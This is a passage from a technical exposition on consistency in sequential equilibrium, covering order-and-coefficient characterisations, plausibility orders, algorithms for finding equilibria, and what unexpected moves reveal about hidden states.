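3. In each information set, keep the histories with the lowest sum and give the others a belief of zero.
4. To divide the belief among the histories that remain, give each action a coefficient. This is its probability if the strategies use it, and any positive number if they do not. Multiply the coefficients and chance probabilities along each history, and set the beliefs in proportion to the results.

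With orders 1, 2, 2 and 3 for players 1 to 4 choosing L, the four-player game gives these sums:

| Players who chose L | Sum of orders | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | no |
| 2 and 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | no |
| 3 and 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | no |

If all the coefficients are 1, the two remaining pairs each get a belief of 1/2. Raising player 2's coefficient to 3 makes the beliefs 3/4 for {1,2} and 1/4 for {1,3}.

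*Characterizing Consistency with Monomials* (Streufert, 2007) proves that an assessment is consistent if and only if some choice of orders and coefficients reproduces its strategies and beliefs. Sufficiency is routine, because the orders and coefficients define a sequence of the kind consistency requires. Necessity is more useful, because it means that one can prove an assessment inconsistent by showing that no orders and coefficients reproduce it, without considering more elaborate sequences.

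Take the belief that puts half on {1,2} and half on {3,4}, and let *k*₁ to *k*₄ be the orders for choosing L. The sums *k*₁ + *k*₂ and *k*₃ + *k*₄ must both equal the minimum, *m*, so the four orders add up to 2*m*. The pairs {1,3} and {2,4} have zero belief, so *k*₁ + *k*₃ and *k*₂ + *k*₄ must both exceed *m*. The four orders then add up to more than 2*m*, a contradiction.

Streufert gives the example of twin girls at bedtime. Both are meant to sleep, and a parent who hears giggling cannot tell whether it came from one girl, the other or both. Each girl's giggling has a positive order, and these orders add, so both giggling has a higher order than either girl giggling alone. The parent can therefore blame either girl, or divide the blame between them in any proportion, but cannot believe that both giggled.

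The history with the fewest surprises doesn't always receive the most probability. In the game with offer C, responder 2 might be unsure whether the proposer offered C, which takes one surprise, or offered A and responder 1 forwarded it, which takes two. If C has order 3 and the other two actions have order 1 each, the history with two surprises has the lower sum and so receives probability 1. Consistency does rule out putting positive probability on a history whose surprises include all those of another history in the same information set and at least one more.

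Milchtaich uses minimal sets of unexpected actions to make this precise and to build a solution concept on it. A set is minimal if its actions make an information set reachable when everyone otherwise follows the strategies, and no smaller part of the set would do so. Each minimal set produces a belief by Bayes' rule, and that belief is always consistent. Conversely, every consistent belief at the information set is a weighted average of these beliefs.

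Being such an average is necessary for consistency but not sufficient. In the four-player game, each pair of players who might have chosen L is a minimal set, so a belief that assigns probability 1 to any one pair is consistent. The belief that assigns probability 1/2 to each of {1,2} and {3,4} is an average of two such beliefs but is not consistent.

### Kreps and Wilson's labels

Kreps and Wilson used almost the same device in 1982. They worked with what they called a basis, which lists the actions that have positive probability and the nodes that have positive belief. Later authors usually call this the support of the assessment. A labelling gives every action a whole number, zero or higher, subject to three conditions:

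- every information set has at least one action labelled 0;
- the actions in the basis are exactly those labelled 0;
- the nodes in the basis are exactly those with the lowest sum of labels in their information sets.

Their lemma states that a basis belongs to some consistent assessment if and only if it has a labelling. Each action's label gives the order of smallness of its probability, without the coefficient.

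The lemma concerns only supports, so it gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for a particular assessment to be consistent. An assessment whose support has no labelling is inconsistent, but a labelling shows only that some assessment with that support is consistent. Suppose player 5 in the four-player game assigns probability 1/2 to {1,2} and 1/10 to each of the other pairs. Every pair has positive probability, so giving each player's choice of L the label 1 works. But the belief is inconsistent, because *p*₁₂*p*₃₄ is 1/20 and *p*₁₃*p*₂₄ is 1/100, and consistency requires them to be equal.

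When the strategies are pure and each belief puts probability one on a single node, the support determines the whole assessment, so a labelling is sufficient as well as necessary for consistency.

Streufert found a gap in Kreps and Wilson's proof of the lemma. They constructed a number for each node and asserted that it equalled the sum of the labels on the path to that node, but this does not follow from their construction. The lemma is still true, and Streufert supplied the missing step using Farkas' lemma, a standard result about when systems of linear inequalities have solutions. The repair matters because Kreps and Wilson used the lemma to prove that sequential and perfect equilibrium outcomes coincide for almost all payoffs.

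*An elementary proof that additive i-likelihood characterizes the supports of consistent assessments* (Streufert, 2015) states the same result without coefficients. A support implies that some nodes are infinitely more likely than others. For example, a node with positive belief is infinitely more likely than one with zero belief in the same information set. The support belongs to a consistent assessment exactly when numbers can be assigned to actions so that their sums represent all these comparisons. *Additive Plausibility Characterizes the Supports of Consistent Assessments* states the result in terms of plausibility.

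### Plausibility orders and belief revision

The method of orders makes consistency easier to check, but it does not explain why anyone's beliefs should have this form. In *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, Bonanno looks for the explanation in AGM theory, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory sets conditions on how people should revise their beliefs, including when new information contradicts them. One way to meet the conditions is to rank all possibilities by plausibility and, on learning something new, to believe that the truth is among the most plausible ones that fit it.

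In a game, the possibilities are histories. Bonanno's plausibility order is a ranking of histories that all players share and that satisfies two further conditions. Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible. And at every history, at least one action leaves the plausibility unchanged, with the same actions doing so at every history in the information set. (If chance moves, all its moves leave plausibility unchanged.)

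An assessment is AGM-consistent if some plausibility order on the histories meets two conditions. An action leaves plausibility unchanged exactly when the player's strategy gives it positive probability, and a player's beliefs give a history positive probability exactly when it is among the most plausible in its information set.

Every consistent assessment is AGM-consistent, but the reverse is not true. For example, the observer who switched from A to B after the second surprise satisfies the AGM conditions with a ranking that places A above B, and "B, then forwarded" above "A, then forwarded". The conditions so far allow the same action to reverse the order of two histories.

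Bonanno therefore also requires that the histories can be numbered, with lower numbers for more plausible ones, so that adding the same action to two histories in an information set raises both numbers by the same amount. The observer's ranking fails this condition because B would need a higher number than A before forwarding and a lower one afterwards. When the condition holds, the amount that an action adds is its order of smallness, which Kreps and Wilson call its label.

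A ranking can pass the consistency check even if the obvious numbering does not. In Bonanno's example, a responder cannot tell offer *b* from offer *c* and may respond with an unexpected action *f*. The unexpected histories rank as follows, from most to least plausible.

| History | Consecutive numbers | Numbers that work |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *b*, then *f* | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | 3 | 4 |
| *d* (a third unexpected offer) | 4 | 5 |
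| *c*, then *f* | 5 | 6 |

With consecutive numbers, *f* adds 1 after *b* and 2 after *c*. With the other numbers, it adds 2 after both, so the ranking meets the condition.

Bonanno proves that rankings with this property correspond exactly to the supports of consistent assessments. As with labels, the proportions need a separate condition, which Bonanno gives in the textbook. There must be a single probability distribution that gives every non-terminal history a positive probability, reproduces the players' beliefs among equally plausible histories, and matches the strategies on the actions they use. Adding the same action to two histories in an information set must also leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

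The conditions on distances and on proportions are together equivalent to consistency, and neither implies the other. The observer who switches from A to B violates only the condition on distances, while two responders who both think A and B possible but assign them different odds violate only the condition on proportions. Bonanno's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires neither condition, so it allows both kinds of disagreement.

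## Checking consistency and finding equilibria by algorithm

The odds-ratio test can prove an assessment inconsistent, but there are infinitely many ways to combine the ratios, so an unsuccessful search does not prove the assessment consistent. Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny showed in 1997 that checking a finite list of combinations is enough. Graf and colleagues supplied the steps that Kohlberg and Reny had stated only informally, and wrote a program that uses the method to find every sequential equilibrium of a small game.

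### From sequences to linear equations

Odds ratios are products and quotients of action probabilities, so taking logarithms turns them into sums and differences. Take the game in which the proposer plans to offer S but could offer A or B. Responder 1 cannot tell A from B and either drops the offer or forwards it to responder 2, who cannot tell them apart either. Let *x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ and *x*ᵣ be the logarithms of the probabilities of offering A, offering B and forwarding, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two responders' beliefs. The trembles must satisfy these equations in the limit:

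| What the equation describes | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Responder 1's odds of A to B | *x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ | log [μ₁(A) / μ₁(B)] |
| Responder 2's odds of A to B | (*x*ₐ + *x*ᵣ) − (*x*ᵦ + *x*ᵣ) = *x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ | log [μ₂(A) / μ₂(B)] |
| Probability of offering A | *x*ₐ | log 0 = −∞ |
| Probability of offering B | *x*ᵦ | log 0 = −∞ |

The other actions have equations like the last two, but these equations share no unknowns with the rest of the system, so they cannot conflict with it.

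Any finite game gives a system of this kind, with one equation for each pair of histories in the same information set and one for each action. In matrix form it is **Ax** = **b**, where **A** depends only on the game tree. In the row for a pair of histories, an action's entry is 1 if only the first history contains it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The strategies and beliefs appear only in **b**, whose entries can be infinite. If two histories both have zero belief, their odds are 0/0, so Graf and colleagues drop the equation.

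The system usually has no exact solution because no finite number equals −∞. It may still have a positive approximate solution, which is a sequence of positive action probabilities whose logarithms make every left side converge to its right side. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to one at each information set gives fully mixed strategies of the kind that consistency requires, so the assessment is consistent exactly when a positive approximate solution exists.

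### Why a finite list is enough

Suppose we multiply each equation by some number and add the results, choosing the multipliers so that all the unknowns cancel. The left side is then zero whatever the trembles are, so the right side must be zero too. The exception is a right side containing ∞ − ∞, which has no definite value and therefore imposes no condition. If **p** is the list of multipliers, the condition is that

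for every **p** with **pA** = 0, the sum of the terms *p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ with *p*ᵢ ≠ 0 is either zero or undefined.

This argument shows only that a consistent assessment must meet the condition. Kohlberg and Reny proved the converse, that every assessment meeting it is consistent.

In the example, subtracting responder 2's equation from responder 1's leaves zero on the left, so the responders' log odds must be equal. If responder 1 is certain of A and responder 2 is certain of B, the right side is ∞ − (−∞) = ∞, and the assessment fails. If both are certain of A, the right side is ∞ − ∞, and the assessment passes. The unknowns also cancel if we take responder 1's equation, subtract the equation for offering A and add the one for offering B. But the right side then contains ∞ − ∞, so this combination does not restrict responder 1's belief.

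There are still infinitely many lists **p** to consider. We can ignore those that give an undefined sum. For each remaining list, the infinite terms in the sum all have the same sign. Since **p** and −**p** pass or fail together, we can keep just the lists whose infinite terms are all +∞. In these lists, *p*ᵢ cannot be negative where *b*ᵢ is ∞, or positive where *b*ᵢ is −∞.

The lists that satisfy these restrictions form a polyhedral cone, a flat-sided set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. A finite number of members, the extreme directions, generate all the others in this way. Only the extreme directions need checking, because if two lists in the cone pass the test, so does any positive combination of them. The two lists' infinite terms have the same sign, so they cannot offset each other.

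Each extreme direction gives one polynomial equation. The entries of **A** are whole numbers, so we can scale the multipliers to be whole numbers as well. When we undo the logarithms, the multipliers become exponents, and the condition becomes an equality between two products of probabilities, with no division or infinite values. Where the original sum was undefined, both products are zero, so the equation holds.

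For the two responders, with β(A) and β(B) as the probabilities of offering A and B, the method gives three equations:

- μ₁(A) μ₂(B) = μ₁(B) μ₂(A)
- μ₁(A) β(B) = μ₁(B) β(A)
- μ₂(A) β(B) = μ₂(B) β(A)

If the proposer sometimes offers A or B, the equations containing β require each responder's odds to match the proposer's strategy. If the proposer always offers S, those equations reduce to 0 = 0, and the responders' odds only have to match each other.

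Checking a single assessment involves only the cone that matches its pattern of infinities. To describe all consistent assessments at once, Graf and colleagues need the cones for every possible pattern. The right side of each equation can be finite, ∞ or −∞, so a system with *M* equations, counting those for actions and for pairs of histories, has up to 3ᴹ cones.

If responder 2 has two possible replies, the example has seven actions and two pairs, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 cones. Five of the actions never distinguish the two histories in a pair, and dropping them leaves 81 cones. Even so, the number of cones grows quickly with the size of the game. In the game where two of four players have deviated, the information set with six histories contains 15 pairs. With the eight actions of those four players, *M* is at least 23, which means more than 94 billion cones. Graf and colleagues' program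 reuses earlier results and skips cones that cannot add new directions, but they still call the number prohibitive for larger games.

### One system for every equilibrium

Sequential rationality adds more equations and inequalities. Because of the one-deviation property, it is enough to compare single actions when beliefs are consistent. At a given information set, let *U* be the payoff that the player expects from the planned strategy and *U*(*a*) the payoff from choosing action *a* there instead, with both calculated from the player's beliefs. For every action,

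*U*(*a*) ≤ *U* and β(*a*) × [*U*(*a*) − *U*] = 0.

The inequality means that no action does better than the strategy. The equation means that the player uses only actions that do as well as the strategy. If we add these conditions to the consistency equations and require all probabilities to be non-negative and to sum to one where they should, the solutions are exactly the sequential equilibria of the game.

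The hidden-quality offer is small enough to solve completely by hand. As before, *g* and *b* are the probabilities of a good and a bad offer, and *p* is the responder's belief that an offer is good. Let *y* be the probability that the responder accepts. Consistency gives the single equation *pb* = (1 − *p*)*g*. The responder expects 2*p* − 1 from accepting and 0 from rejecting. The proposer expects 2 from staying out, 3*y* from a good offer and *y* from a bad one. The system has three groups of solutions:

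- *g* = 1, *b* = 0, *p* = 1 and *y* = 1;
- *g* = *b* = 0, *p* is below 1/2 and *y* = 0;
- *g* = *b* = 0, *p* = 1/2 and *y* is anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

When *p* is exactly 1/2, the responder is indifferent and can accept up to two thirds of the time without raising the proposer's expected payoff from a good offer above 2. These equilibria are easy to miss if one looks only for strategies without randomisation.

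For more complex systems, Graf and colleagues use cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an algorithm that divides the solutions into cells. It describes each cell one variable at a time, giving each variable a range that depends only on the variables before it. One can find a particular equilibrium by choosing values in that order within these ranges. One can also leave a payoff or a chance probability as an unknown and solve a family of games at once.

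Graf and colleagues demonstrate the method on Selten's horse, a three-player game that takes its name from the shape of its tree. Player 1 chooses D or C. After C, player 2 chooses *d* or *c*, and *c* ends the game with a payoff of 1 for everyone. Player 3 moves after D and also after C followed by *d*, without knowing which has happened. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are:

| Earlier moves | Player 3 chooses L | Player 3 chooses R |
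|---|---|---|
| D | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C, then *d* | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Consistency again reduces to one equation, μ(D) β(C) β(*d*) = μ(C*d*) β(D). The algorithm returns two cells, and in both, player 1 chooses C and player 2 chooses *c*. In one cell, player 3 would choose R and believes that D has probability 1/3 or less. In the other, player 3 believes that D has probability exactly 1/3 and would choose L with a positive probability of at most 1/4. A higher probability of L would tempt player 2 to choose *d*, which gives player 2 a payoff of 4 if player 3 responds with L.

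The output is exact and complete, but the running time of cylindrical algebraic decomposition is doubly exponential in the number of variables, so the exponent itself grows exponentially. The problem has roughly one variable for each action and one for each history in an information set. Graf and colleagues report that their program can solve Selten's horse and small signalling games, but they give no running times. They hope that improvements will allow it to solve Kuhn poker, a very simplified form of poker.

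### Working through the supports one at a time

Azhar, McLennan and Reif (2005), in *Computation of equilibria in noncooperative games*, had already outlined another way to find all sequential equilibria. Their algorithm lists the consistent bases, or supports, and writes a separate polynomial system for each. Each basis specifies which probabilities are zero, so its system doesn't need equations that cover every pattern of zeros.

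The difficulty is that the number of bases can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Even the hidden-quality offer has 63 candidates, because the proposer can use any of 7 combinations of actions, the responder can use any of 3, and the responder's belief can include G, B or both. Of these candidates, 27 are consistent.

Azhar and colleagues also show that their algorithm finds the connected components of the set of sequential equilibria using memory of order *S*(*n*)³, where *S*(*n*) is the memory needed to record a position in a game defined by its rules. (A connected component is a group of equilibria that one can move between continuously.) The algorithm may still be slow, because it can reuse the same memory for an enormous number of steps. The result was theoretical, and Graf and colleagues believe that their program was the first to solve general finite games of this kind symbolically.

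### Following a path to one equilibrium

Applied work often needs only one equilibrium, and a numerical approximation may be good enough. In *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, Yiyin Cao and Chuangyin Dang base a method for this on two small numbers, ε, which controls the size of the trembles, and γ, which is a margin of error in the players' choices. At each information set, any action that is worse than another by more than γ is played only with its tremble probability. Letting first ε and then γ go to zero gives a sequential equilibrium in the limit, and every sequential equilibrium can be obtained this way.

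One way to compute a sequential equilibrium is to construct a family of artificial games indexed by a number *t* that falls from 1 to 0. When *t* is 1, the real payoffs have no weight and players incur a penalty for departing from a fully mixed starting strategy that the user chooses, so the solution is easy to find. As *t* falls, the real payoffs gain weight and the penalty shrinks.

The program follows the solution in small steps, estimating the next point and then correcting the estimate. The strategies stay fully mixed until the end, so Bayes' rule determines every belief along the way. The path is therefore the converging sequence that consistency requires. The program finds one equilibrium, which may depend on the starting strategy, and does not show whether others exist.

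In the only sequential equilibrium of one test game, a player chooses an action with probability 2/7, or about 0.285714. The method gave 0.285710. Gambit, an established software package that uses an earlier path-following method by Theodore Turocy, gave 0.284830.

Cao and Dang then timed two versions of their method on random games, using ten games of each size on a server with 512 GB of memory. These are some of the times for the faster version:

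| Game | Information sets | Average time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players with 2, 10 and 10 actions | 4 | 36 | 61 |
| 3 players with 2, 25 and 25 actions | 4 | 189 | 253 |
| 4 players, each seeing only the previous move | 10 | 29 | 63 |
| 7 players, each seeing only the previous move | 16 | 2,226 | 8,207 |
| 2 players with 3 moves each | 32 | 65 | 97 |
| 2 players with 4 moves each | 128 | 681 | 1,283 |

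These games are far too hard for the exact method, but some of the times are long for games of modest size. The times also vary widely, from under 10 minutes to more than two hours among the seven-player games.

The path may also be long. Cao and Dang cite a result by Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani that following paths of this general kind to their end is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Cao and Dang note that the result extends to their own method and to Turocy's.

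### Settling for a weaker condition

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) drop Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition to try to solve larger games. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, they search instead for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium based on Bonanno's plausibility orders, and they cover only two-player games.

Their algorithm adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for approximating Nash equilibria in games such as poker. The standard method makes many passes through the game tree. At each information set, it keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better the action would have done than the strategy in use. On the next pass, it gives more probability to actions with larger positive totals. After the last pass, it averages the strategies from all the passes.

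The standard method weights regret by the probability that the other players' choices lead to the information set, so a poor plan at an unreached set adds almost no regret. Konicki and colleagues remove this weighting and calculate regret as if play had reached the set, using the beliefs held there. After each pass, the algorithm updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule at sets that the strategies reach. At other sets, it divides the belief equally among the most plausible histories.

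Equal division is simple, but it can conflict with Bayes' rule when one unreached information set follows another. Suppose a responder sees an unexpected offer and considers histories A and B equally likely. If the responder continues, play always reaches their next information set after A, but after B it does so only if a fair coin lands heads. The responder should then raise the probability of A to 2/3 at that information set. Equal division would keep it at 1/2, because both histories are still equally plausible in Bonanno's sense. This kind of failure to update an earlier belief can also undermine the one-deviation property. The algorithm's beliefs therefore need a further check where chance moves or randomised actions separate unreached information sets.

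The advantage is speed, since the time for each pass grows in proportion to the number of histories times the square of the largest number of actions at any information set. For two-player zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues prove that after *T* passes the regret at an information set is at most the range of payoffs times the number of actions there, divided by √*T*. Halving this bound takes four times as many passes.

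Konicki and colleagues tested the algorithm on games that are not zero-sum, which the proof does not cover. The games came from simulations of two variants of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes over several rounds, with about 1,200 games from the smaller variant and 800 from the larger. For each game, they recorded the most a player could gain by changing one action at any information set. With payoffs of around 10, this gain averaged 0.0104 in the smaller variant after 500 passes and 0.0073 after 5,000. In the larger variant, it fell from 0.0113 to 0.0096.

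The approximations are close, but ten times as many passes reduced the error by only 30% and 15%, whereas the bound for zero-sum games falls by 68%. More computation may therefore not bring the error close to zero in games like these. Running times were usually longer than the standard method's but of the same order of magnitude.

Konicki and colleagues use such equilibria to study games that a computer can simulate but that are too complicated to write out. The analyst builds a small model of the game, solves it, adds strategies that do well against the solution, and repeats. In a Goofspiel variant, guiding this process with perfect Bayesian equilibrium mostly produced better models than guiding it with unrefined Nash equilibrium. In a bargaining game with alternating offers and private outside options, there was no clear difference. They suggest that this was because most information sets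 in the bargaining models contained only one history, so the player to move usually knew what had happened and beliefs made little difference.

### The difficulty of verifying an equilibrium

Checking a complete assessment is much easier than finding one. Optimality requires one comparison for each action. Streufert's theorem on orders and coefficients gives a way to check consistency without the cones. The orders must satisfy a system of linear equations and inequalities that depends only on which probabilities are zero, and linear programming can solve this system efficiently. The logarithms of the coefficients must satisfy a separate system of linear equations. If both systems have solutions, the assessment is consistent.

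The problem is harder if we have the strategies but not the beliefs, because we then have to find out whether any consistent beliefs make the strategies optimal, and the number of possible supports for those beliefs can grow exponentially. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen proved in 2010 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is trembling-hand perfect, even when the strategies involve no randomisation and all players move simultaneously. They proved similar results for several other refinements, including the strategy part of sequential equilibrium. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

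## What a surprising first move can reveal about the state of the world

After an unexpected offer, the responder often wants to know about something that chance determined before play began, such as a product's quality. The offer is evidence about this state of the world only if the proposer was more likely to make it in some states than in others. Under consistency, that depends on what the proposer knew, because a tremble, like a planned action, has a single probability at each information set.

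### When the proposer knows the state

In one version of the hidden-quality offer, chance makes the quality good with probability 0.9 and only the proposer learns it. Suppose that neither type of proposer plans to make an offer. The two types move at different information sets, so they can tremble at different rates. If the good type makes an offer by mistake with probability *t*₁ and the bad type with probability *t*₂, the responder's belief that the offer is good is

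0.9*t*₁ / (0.9*t*₁ + 0.1*t*₂).

This equals 1/2 if the bad type trembles nine times as often as the good type, and it goes to 0 or 1 if one type's trembles vanish faster than the other's.

The same method produces any belief about any number of types. Suppose type θ has prior probability π(θ) and we want the responder to assign it probability ν(θ) after the offer. Let type θ make the offer with probability εν(θ)/π(θ), or ε² if ν(θ) is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these probabilities by π(θ), so the responder's belief converges to ν as ε goes to zero.

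Beliefs after one unexpected offer restrict beliefs after another only if the two offers share an earlier move, as in Pimienta's example. So when an informed player makes a single move and an uninformed player replies, consistency adds no restrictions to weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. For this reason, *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) defines sequential equilibrium for such games by requiring Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path.

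Rasmusen found it unjustified to believe that weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, but even that belief is consistent. Ruling it out requires a different kind of condition, such as one based on which types could gain from the move.

### When the proposer does not know the state

Now suppose that neither player learns the quality. The proposer has only one information set, so the probability *t* of an unplanned offer is the same whether the quality is good or bad. The responder's belief is

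0.9*t* / (0.9*t* + 0.1*t*) = 0.9.

The probability of the tremble cancels in Bayes' rule, so the responder's belief after an unexpected offer is still the prior. The responder therefore accepts, and the proposer does better by making an offer than by staying out. This means "stay out, reject" is not a sequential equilibrium of this game, although it is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

A deviation cannot signal what the deviator does not know. Game theorists usually credit this general principle to Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, explains that a player who cannot tell two nodes apart is equally likely to tremble at either. In games where several players have independent types, beliefs about one player's type can therefore change only in response to that player's own actions.

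Merotto and Wolitzky (2026) state the principle formally in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*. Suppose *x* and *y* are nodes in the same information set, and the same action leads from *x* to *x*′ and from *y* to *y*′. Then the odds of *x*′ against *y*′ must equal the odds of *x* against *y*. The principle thus covers ignorance of other players' moves as well as of chance moves. This is why the responder who forwarded an unseen offer could not reveal which offer it was.

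Merotto and Wolitzky doubt that the principle is always reasonable. In their example, firms A and B decide simultaneously whether to invest, and firm C sees B's decision, but not A's, before deciding. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that does not invest earns 0. All three plan to invest. If B does not invest, C must still believe that A did, because B did not know what A was doing. C therefore invests, expecting to earn 2 − 3/2 = 1/2. But C might suspect that a shock had stopped both A and B from investing, in which case C would lose 1/2 by investing alone. Sequential equilibrium does not allow this suspicion unless the game includes the shock as a chance move.

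Adding such possibilities to the game can change the answer, even if they are very unlikely. Suppose that in the hidden-quality offer there is a one-in-a-million chance that the proposer has learned the quality. Suppose also that an informed proposer with a bad product makes an offer by mistake with probability ε, and every other proposer does so with probability ε². As ε goes to zero, the prior stays fixed at one in a million, but ε² becomes negligible relative to ε. In the limit, the responder is therefore certain that an unexpected offer comes from an informed proposer with a bad product, and "stay out, reject" is a sequential equilibrium again. The principle rules out this equilibrium only if the responder is sure that the proposer is uninformed.

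### An unexpected experiment

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) applies the principle to information design, in which the opening move determines what the responder will learn. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither player sees it. The proposer chooses an experiment, which is a rule giving the probability of each result, 0 or 1, in each state. The responder sees the experiment and its result, then chooses action 0 or action 1. Action 0 gives the responder a payoff of 0, while action 1 gives 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The proposer wants the responder to choose action 1 in both states.

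If the responder gives state 1 probability *r*, action 1 is worth *r* − 2(1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 2. The responder takes it only if *r* is at least 2/3, so the prior of 1/2 is not enough. The proposer's best experiment always gives result 1 in state 1, and gives it half the time in state 0. After result 1,

*r* = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3,

which is just enough. The responder takes action 1 with probability 3/4. No experiment can do better, because the responder's beliefs must average 1/2, and they could not do so if they were 2/3 or more in over three quarters of cases.

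This calculation assumes that the responder would apply Bayes' rule to the prior after any experiment. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires this only for experiments the proposer was expected to choose. In one such equilibrium, the proposer chooses full disclosure, an experiment whose result always matches the state, and so gets action 1 only half the time. If the proposer switched to the best experiment and the result was 1, the responder would be certain that the state was 0 and take action 0.

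That belief is absurd, since result 1 is twice as likely in state 1 as in state 0. Suppose the responder treats every unexpected experiment this way, believing the state is 0 unless the result rules it out. A deviation then leads to action 1 only if its result proves that the state is 1. This happens at most half the time, so no deviation improves on full disclosure. The same beliefs would support any experiment that persuades the responder at least half the time.

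To apply sequential equilibrium, we have to limit the proposer to a finite menu of experiments. The proposer does not know the state, so the probability *t* of choosing the best experiment by mistake is the same in both states. After result 1, the belief in state 1 is

(1/2 × *t*) / (1/2 × *t* + 1/2 × *t* × 1/2) = 2/3.

The responder has to take the result at face value. At exactly 2/3 the responder is indifferent and could still choose action 0, so the argument works only if the menu includes a slightly more informative experiment. If result 1 has probability 0.49 in state 0 instead of 0.5, *r* is about 0.671 and the responder strictly prefers action 1. The proposer then gets action 1 with probability 0.745, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. Full disclosure is therefore not a sequential equilibrium, and if the menu is fine enough, the proposer chooses an experiment close to the best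 one.

Applied work often reaches this conclusion without stating the assumption behind it. Watson looked at ten articles on games of this broad kind from leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023. Seven did not analyse a fully specified game, and one did not formally define its equilibrium concept.

Redrawing the game tree can sometimes help. If chance picks the experiment's result first, and the state only after the responder has acted, the state is a future event, and even weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the responder to use the correct probabilities. This doesn't work when there are two proposers, each with a separate responder and a separate state, and each proposer observes the other pair's state before choosing an experiment, because chance cannot pick both states after the responders have acted. Watson's condition, plain consistency, gives the same beliefs as full consistency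 without trembles, and it also works with infinitely many experiments.

The responder has more reason for suspicion if the proposer can hide results. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the proposer privately runs experiments and then chooses which results to show the responder, who does not know how many experiments the proposer was able to run. Arieli and Stewart argue that an unexpected experiment may change the responder's view of how many experiments the proposer ran, and therefore of what the proposer might be hiding. This is their reply to the objection that the experiment should inform the responder only through its content, since the proposer chose it without knowing the state.

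Watson's best experiment illustrates the effect. If the proposer ran it once, result 1 raises the probability of state 1 to 2/3. If the proposer ran it twice and would show result 1 whenever it appeared, the probability is only 4/7, because in state 0 at least one of two runs gives result 1 with probability 3/4. This is consistent with the principle, because the proposer knew nothing when choosing the experiments but had seen the results when choosing what to show.

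Arieli and Stewart's main result places no restriction on beliefs after unexpected disclosures. A stricter version requires the responder to exclude any state that the disclosed evidence rules out.

### When the proposer knows part of the state

Suppose that the proposer in the hidden-quality offer has an inspection report but does not know the quality itself. Half of all products pass inspection. A product that passes is good with probability 0.9, and one that fails is good with probability 0.3. The probability of an unexpected offer can depend on the report, but not on anything else about the quality. If *w* is the responder's belief that the product passed, the belief that it is good must be

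0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*).

Trembles can produce any *w* from 0 to 1, so the responder's belief in good quality can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, but not outside that range. Rejecting is optimal if *w* is 1/3 or less, so "stay out, reject" is a sequential equilibrium. It would not be one if failed products were good with probability 0.6, because even a responder who was certain that the product had failed would accept, and a proposer with a passing report would then make an offer.

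Watson proves a general version of this result. Chance draws a state θ with prior probability π(θ), the proposer learns something about it and acts, and a responder then makes an observation λ, which can depend on both the state and the action. A plan *s* specifies what the proposer would do after each thing it might learn. Let Θ(λ, *s*) be the set of states in which plan *s* would lead to observation λ. When the number of plans is finite, the responder's belief about the state must have the form

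μ(θ | λ) = Σ ρ(*s* | λ) π(θ | Θ(λ, *s*)),

where the sum runs over the plans that could have led to λ.

The responder forms a belief in two steps. First, the responder forms a belief ρ about which plan the proposer followed. Then, for each plan, the responder conditions the prior over states on those in which that plan would have led to the observation. A surprise does not determine ρ, but the second step always uses the prior.

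In the inspection example, an offer is good with probability 0.9 if the proposer planned to make one only after a pass, 0.3 if only after a fail, and 0.6 if in both cases. The responder's belief must be an average of these three probabilities.

The two earlier cases also fit the formula. If the proposer knows the whole state, then for each state there is a plan in which the proposer makes the offer only in that state, so every belief is possible. If the proposer knows nothing, a plan is an action, and the responder's belief is the prior updated on what the responder has observed.

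### When responders have private signals

Suppose again that the proposer knows the quality, but now the responder also has a private test. The test is favourable with probability 0.8 if the quality is good and 0.4 if it is bad. With *t*₁ and *t*₂ as the trembles of the good and bad types, the odds that an unexpected offer is good are

- 9 × (*t*₁/*t*₂) × (0.8/0.4) after a favourable test;
- 9 × (*t*₁/*t*₂) × (0.2/0.6) after an unfavourable one.

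The ratio *t*₁/*t*₂ can take any value, but it must be the same in both lines because the proposer does not see the test result, so the trembles cannot depend on it. The odds after a favourable test are therefore six times the odds after an unfavourable one, whatever the trembles are.

If the responder would think good and bad quality equally likely after an unfavourable test, they must assign probability 6/7 to good quality after a favourable one. The responder can reject the offer after either result only if they assign good quality a probability of at most 1/7 after an unfavourable test. A responder who is certain of the quality after one result must be certain of the same quality after the other. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium would allow any pair of beliefs after the two results.

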